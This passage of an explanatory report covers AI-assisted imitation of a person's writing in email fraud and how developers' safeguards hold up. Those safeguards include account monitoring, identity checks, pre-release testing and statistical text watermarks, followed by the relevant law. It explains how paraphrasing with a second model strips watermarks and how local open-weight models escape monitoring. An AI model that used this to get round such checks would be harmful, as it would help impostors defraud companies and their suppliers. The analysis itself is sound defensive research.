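Letting users imitate only their own writing style wouldn't stop an intruder in a director's account, because the software would take the intruder for the director. The developer could require a fresh passkey sign-in before style imitation works on a new device. An intruder who had only stolen a web session would then have to write the email some other way. Assistants who draft for several people would need each person's recorded permission, a modest burden in a company that already manages access to mailboxes. Nobody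 seems to have tested how much fraud these measures would prevent.

General chatbots leave a larger gap because they accept any text the user pastes in. If a user pastes in thirty emails, the chatbot can't reliably tell who wrote them. It could compare them with the user's earlier writing, but style checks make many errors, and this one would also block ghostwriters from imitating their clients.

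Developers have done more to control imitation of faces and voices than of writing style. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) describes consent controls for OpenAI's video generator, which also puts visible and invisible signs of origin in every video. Google accepts complaints from people about AI-generated images and videos of themselves, but not about text, and checks their identity with a selfie. A selfie can show fairly well that a face in a video belongs to the person complaining, but a writing style is harder to tie to one person because many people share habits such as writing short emails with dashes.

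### Monitoring accounts and sharing warnings

In its early years OpenAI reviewed the applications that other companies built on its models, and in 2021 it clarified that it did not allow tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. According to the change log in its policy, OpenAI stopped requiring companies to register applications in November 2022 and began monitoring for violations both automatically and manually instead. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a similar mix of automated systems and human review. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of violations, slow down their access or close their accounts.

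Monitoring has one advantage over refusal, because it lets developers examine many requests together. They can easily recognise an account that imitates forty directors at forty companies in a week, always to ask about bank details, even if each email is unremarkable on its own. Monitoring is therefore weakest against a careful thief who needs only one message and sends it before anyone reviews the account.

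Developers close many accounts. Anthropic closed 1.45 million between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers violations of every kind, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it doesn't show how many users had imitated a real person. It also doesn't show how many of the account owners opened new ones.

Identity checks make it harder for banned users to come back. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to verify some users' identities, and that the contract restricts what Persona may do with the data. However, honest users also have to hand over identity documents, and a thief may have someone else's.

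A developer could also warn others about what it finds. Fraudsters move between services, so a rival company could use the email addresses and web domains from a closed account to find the same people. The most useful detail to share is probably the bank account number in the forged request, because the developer may have it before any money moves. The Oregon wire was recalled because a bank knew about the thief's account, and a warning from a developer might sometimes prevent the payment.

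This argument is based on how the fraud works, and no measured reduction in losses supports it. A mistaken warning would also do more damage than a wrongly closed account, because a bank might freeze an honest supplier's money after a chatbot company misread a draft. Somebody would have to review each warning before sending it, and the supplier would need a quick way to object.

### Testing imitation before release

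Gupta and Ishihara's results differed greatly between models released within months of one another, so a developer could test each new model before release. It would give the model varying amounts of people's writing, with their consent, and measure how often software and acquaintances accept the imitations as genuine. It would also record how often the model refuses fraudulent requests and how often it mistakenly refuses legitimate requests from directors and speechwriters, because a model that refused everybody would do well on the first measure.

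Iofinova and colleagues want better measures of imitation. Researchers often score imitations by how many word sequences they share with a person's real writing, but that score is a poor guide to whether a recipient would believe them. A good measure would also show how much text an attacker needs. Researchers could then estimate how many victims of past data leaks have had enough of their mail published to be imitated.

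Developers' rules make independent testing harder. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic's forbids deliberately bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation. These rules are understandable, since a thief could claim to be a researcher. But outsiders who repeat the 2024 experiments on current models without the developer's permission risk losing their accounts.

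### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer puts into a model's output so that software can recognise it later. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known design in 2023. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token, and the watermark slightly changes which of them it picks:

1. Before each token, the program combines the preceding token with a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half.
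2. It raises the probability of every green token a little, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. To test a text, somebody with the key repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens.

A person who knows nothing of the key will pick green tokens about half the time. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test computes

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T / 2)

which measures how far the count is above one half, in units of its normal random variation. Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 75%. A watermarked text of 200 tokens then has about 150 green ones and z is about 7, which would practically never happen by chance. The director's request has about 25 tokens, so z would be only about 2.5. The table shows what this means in practice, if each token is green or red independently.

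| Length | Flag the text if it has at least | Human texts wrongly flagged | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 18 green tokens | 2.2% | 73% |
| 25 tokens | 23 green tokens | 0.001% | 3% |
| 200 tokens | 130 green tokens | 0.001% | Over 99.9% |

For short messages, the lower threshold raises too many false alarms for everyday mail, and the higher one misses nearly every watermarked text. Routine phrases make detection even harder. After "before Thursday's", for example, the model has few sensible next words, so the watermark has less influence on which one it picks. A developer can favour green tokens more strongly, but then the model picks worse words, and may drop the director's "ta" because it is red.

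Paraphrasing removes much of the pattern. Iofinova and colleagues describe attacks in which a second model rewrites the text, sometimes several times. The new wording has different pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the green share moves back towards one half. A developer could respond by storing everything its model writes and searching those records for texts with the same meaning. This would mean keeping its customers' correspondence, and it wouldn't help with text from other developers' models.

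Even a watermark that survived all this would, like a perfect AI detector, be unable to show that a request was fake, because the director's genuine requests may be machine-written too.

A developer could give each account its own key, so that the watermark identified the account that produced the text. This also fails on short messages, because even with the stricter threshold of 23 green tokens out of 25, a search through a million accounts' keys would find about ten matches by chance. The method might help investigators who have a long correspondence to test, if the thief used a hosted model and didn't paraphrase its output.

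### Models that anyone can download

All these measures depend on the attacker using a service the developer controls. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer has no account to close and can't review the requests. The attacker can also leave out the watermark, because they control the software that chooses the tokens.

The largest field experiment on personalised phishing shows that it is practical for attackers to run models on their own hardware. Czybik and colleagues used only local models because they assumed that an attacker would avoid cloud services to stay secret, and they made no special effort to optimise the prompts. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the most convincing imitations also came from a small downloadable model, not the commercial chatbots.

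The same method has a good use. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2026) studied how people can train a model on their own email without sending the archive to an outside company. Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, who helped develop the method, also warn about easy imitation in a position paper. They report that evaluators who were told to be suspicious still rated more than half of the emails as genuine when a model had trained on about 75 real ones. They also trained models on the mail of two Enron employees and used the models to write false confessions and pleas for money. Generating a 200-word email took about 20 seconds on an ordinary MacBook Pro.

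A ban on such training would take a private option away from honest users and would be very hard to enforce. Developers also can't recall a model after release. Meta's rules for Llama 3 forbid impersonation, but Meta can't watch what people do with their copies. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta released its newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That standard software licence contains no rule about impersonation.

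Safeguards on hosted models can still be useful. Many people who might imitate someone have no technical skill, such as the resentful acquaintance in Iofinova and colleagues' account who wants to send a rude resignation in a victim's name. Some criminals also evidently prefer to pay for convenience. Iofinova and colleagues cite a report of FraudGPT, a black-market service that sells malicious text by subscription, which would have few customers if running a private model were easy for everyone.

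Extra effort matters most to attackers with thin profits. By Heiding and colleagues' formula, an attacker with a 10% click rate earns about 23 cents per email. A safeguard that added 25 cents to the cost of each email, through failed attempts and closed accounts, would make that attacker lose money. The same 25 cents wouldn't deter someone who hopes to divert a $20,000 supplier payment. Yet this attacker has the most reason to imitate a particular colleague, and has a captured mailbox to train on.

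Iofinova and colleagues propose controls on the models themselves. Sites that distribute open-weight models, such as Hugging Face, already let a publisher require registration or approval before a download, but modified versions can appear on the same site without those conditions. They want such sites to apply a model's original conditions to every version derived from it, with automated checks for similarity. They also suggest slightly changing the parameters of each downloaded copy, so that an unauthorised copy can be traced to whoever first downloaded it.

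Such a mark is in the model and not in the emails, so investigators would have to find the thief's copy before they could trace it. The controls also wouldn't affect models already in circulation, as Iofinova and colleagues acknowledge. They might slow the spread of future ones, but researchers and hobbyists would have to register for software they can now use freely. Iofinova and colleagues also ask developers to do more safety training, but fine-tuning a model on someone's emails can undo that training even if the user doesn't intend it.

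They consider the objection that cryptography should solve the problem instead. They support signed messages but doubt that most people will use them soon. They also point out that an acquaintance with access to the victim's devices could send a forgery with a valid signature.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to imposing a duty on developers. Article 50 requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. The duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote, so an email that the user wrote and a model polished may not need a mark.

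The Act does less to address imitation itself. Its definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, as Iofinova and colleagues note, so a text in the director's style isn't one. Article 50 also requires people to disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. This requirement doesn't cover a private email to a finance department.

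In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule in 2024 against posing as a business or its representatives. A thief who writes as the director of a company probably breaks this rule, but it applies to the impostor, not the model's developer. The commission also proposed to extend the rule to impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply goods or services when they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use them for impersonation. Under that wording, a developer's liability would depend largely on what it could see. A developer that reviewed an account full of forged payment requests and left it open would be much more likely to be liable than one whose model had written a single ordinary email.

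California's laws of the same year leave similar gaps. Iofinova and colleagues point out that one law protects people's voices and images, but not their writing style, from AI replicas. Another, on AI transparency, applies to systems with more than a million users, so it may not cover a model that somebody has downloaded and modified. If a thief copied a director's writing style, the director could complain of the fraud but would have a much less certain claim over the imitation itself.
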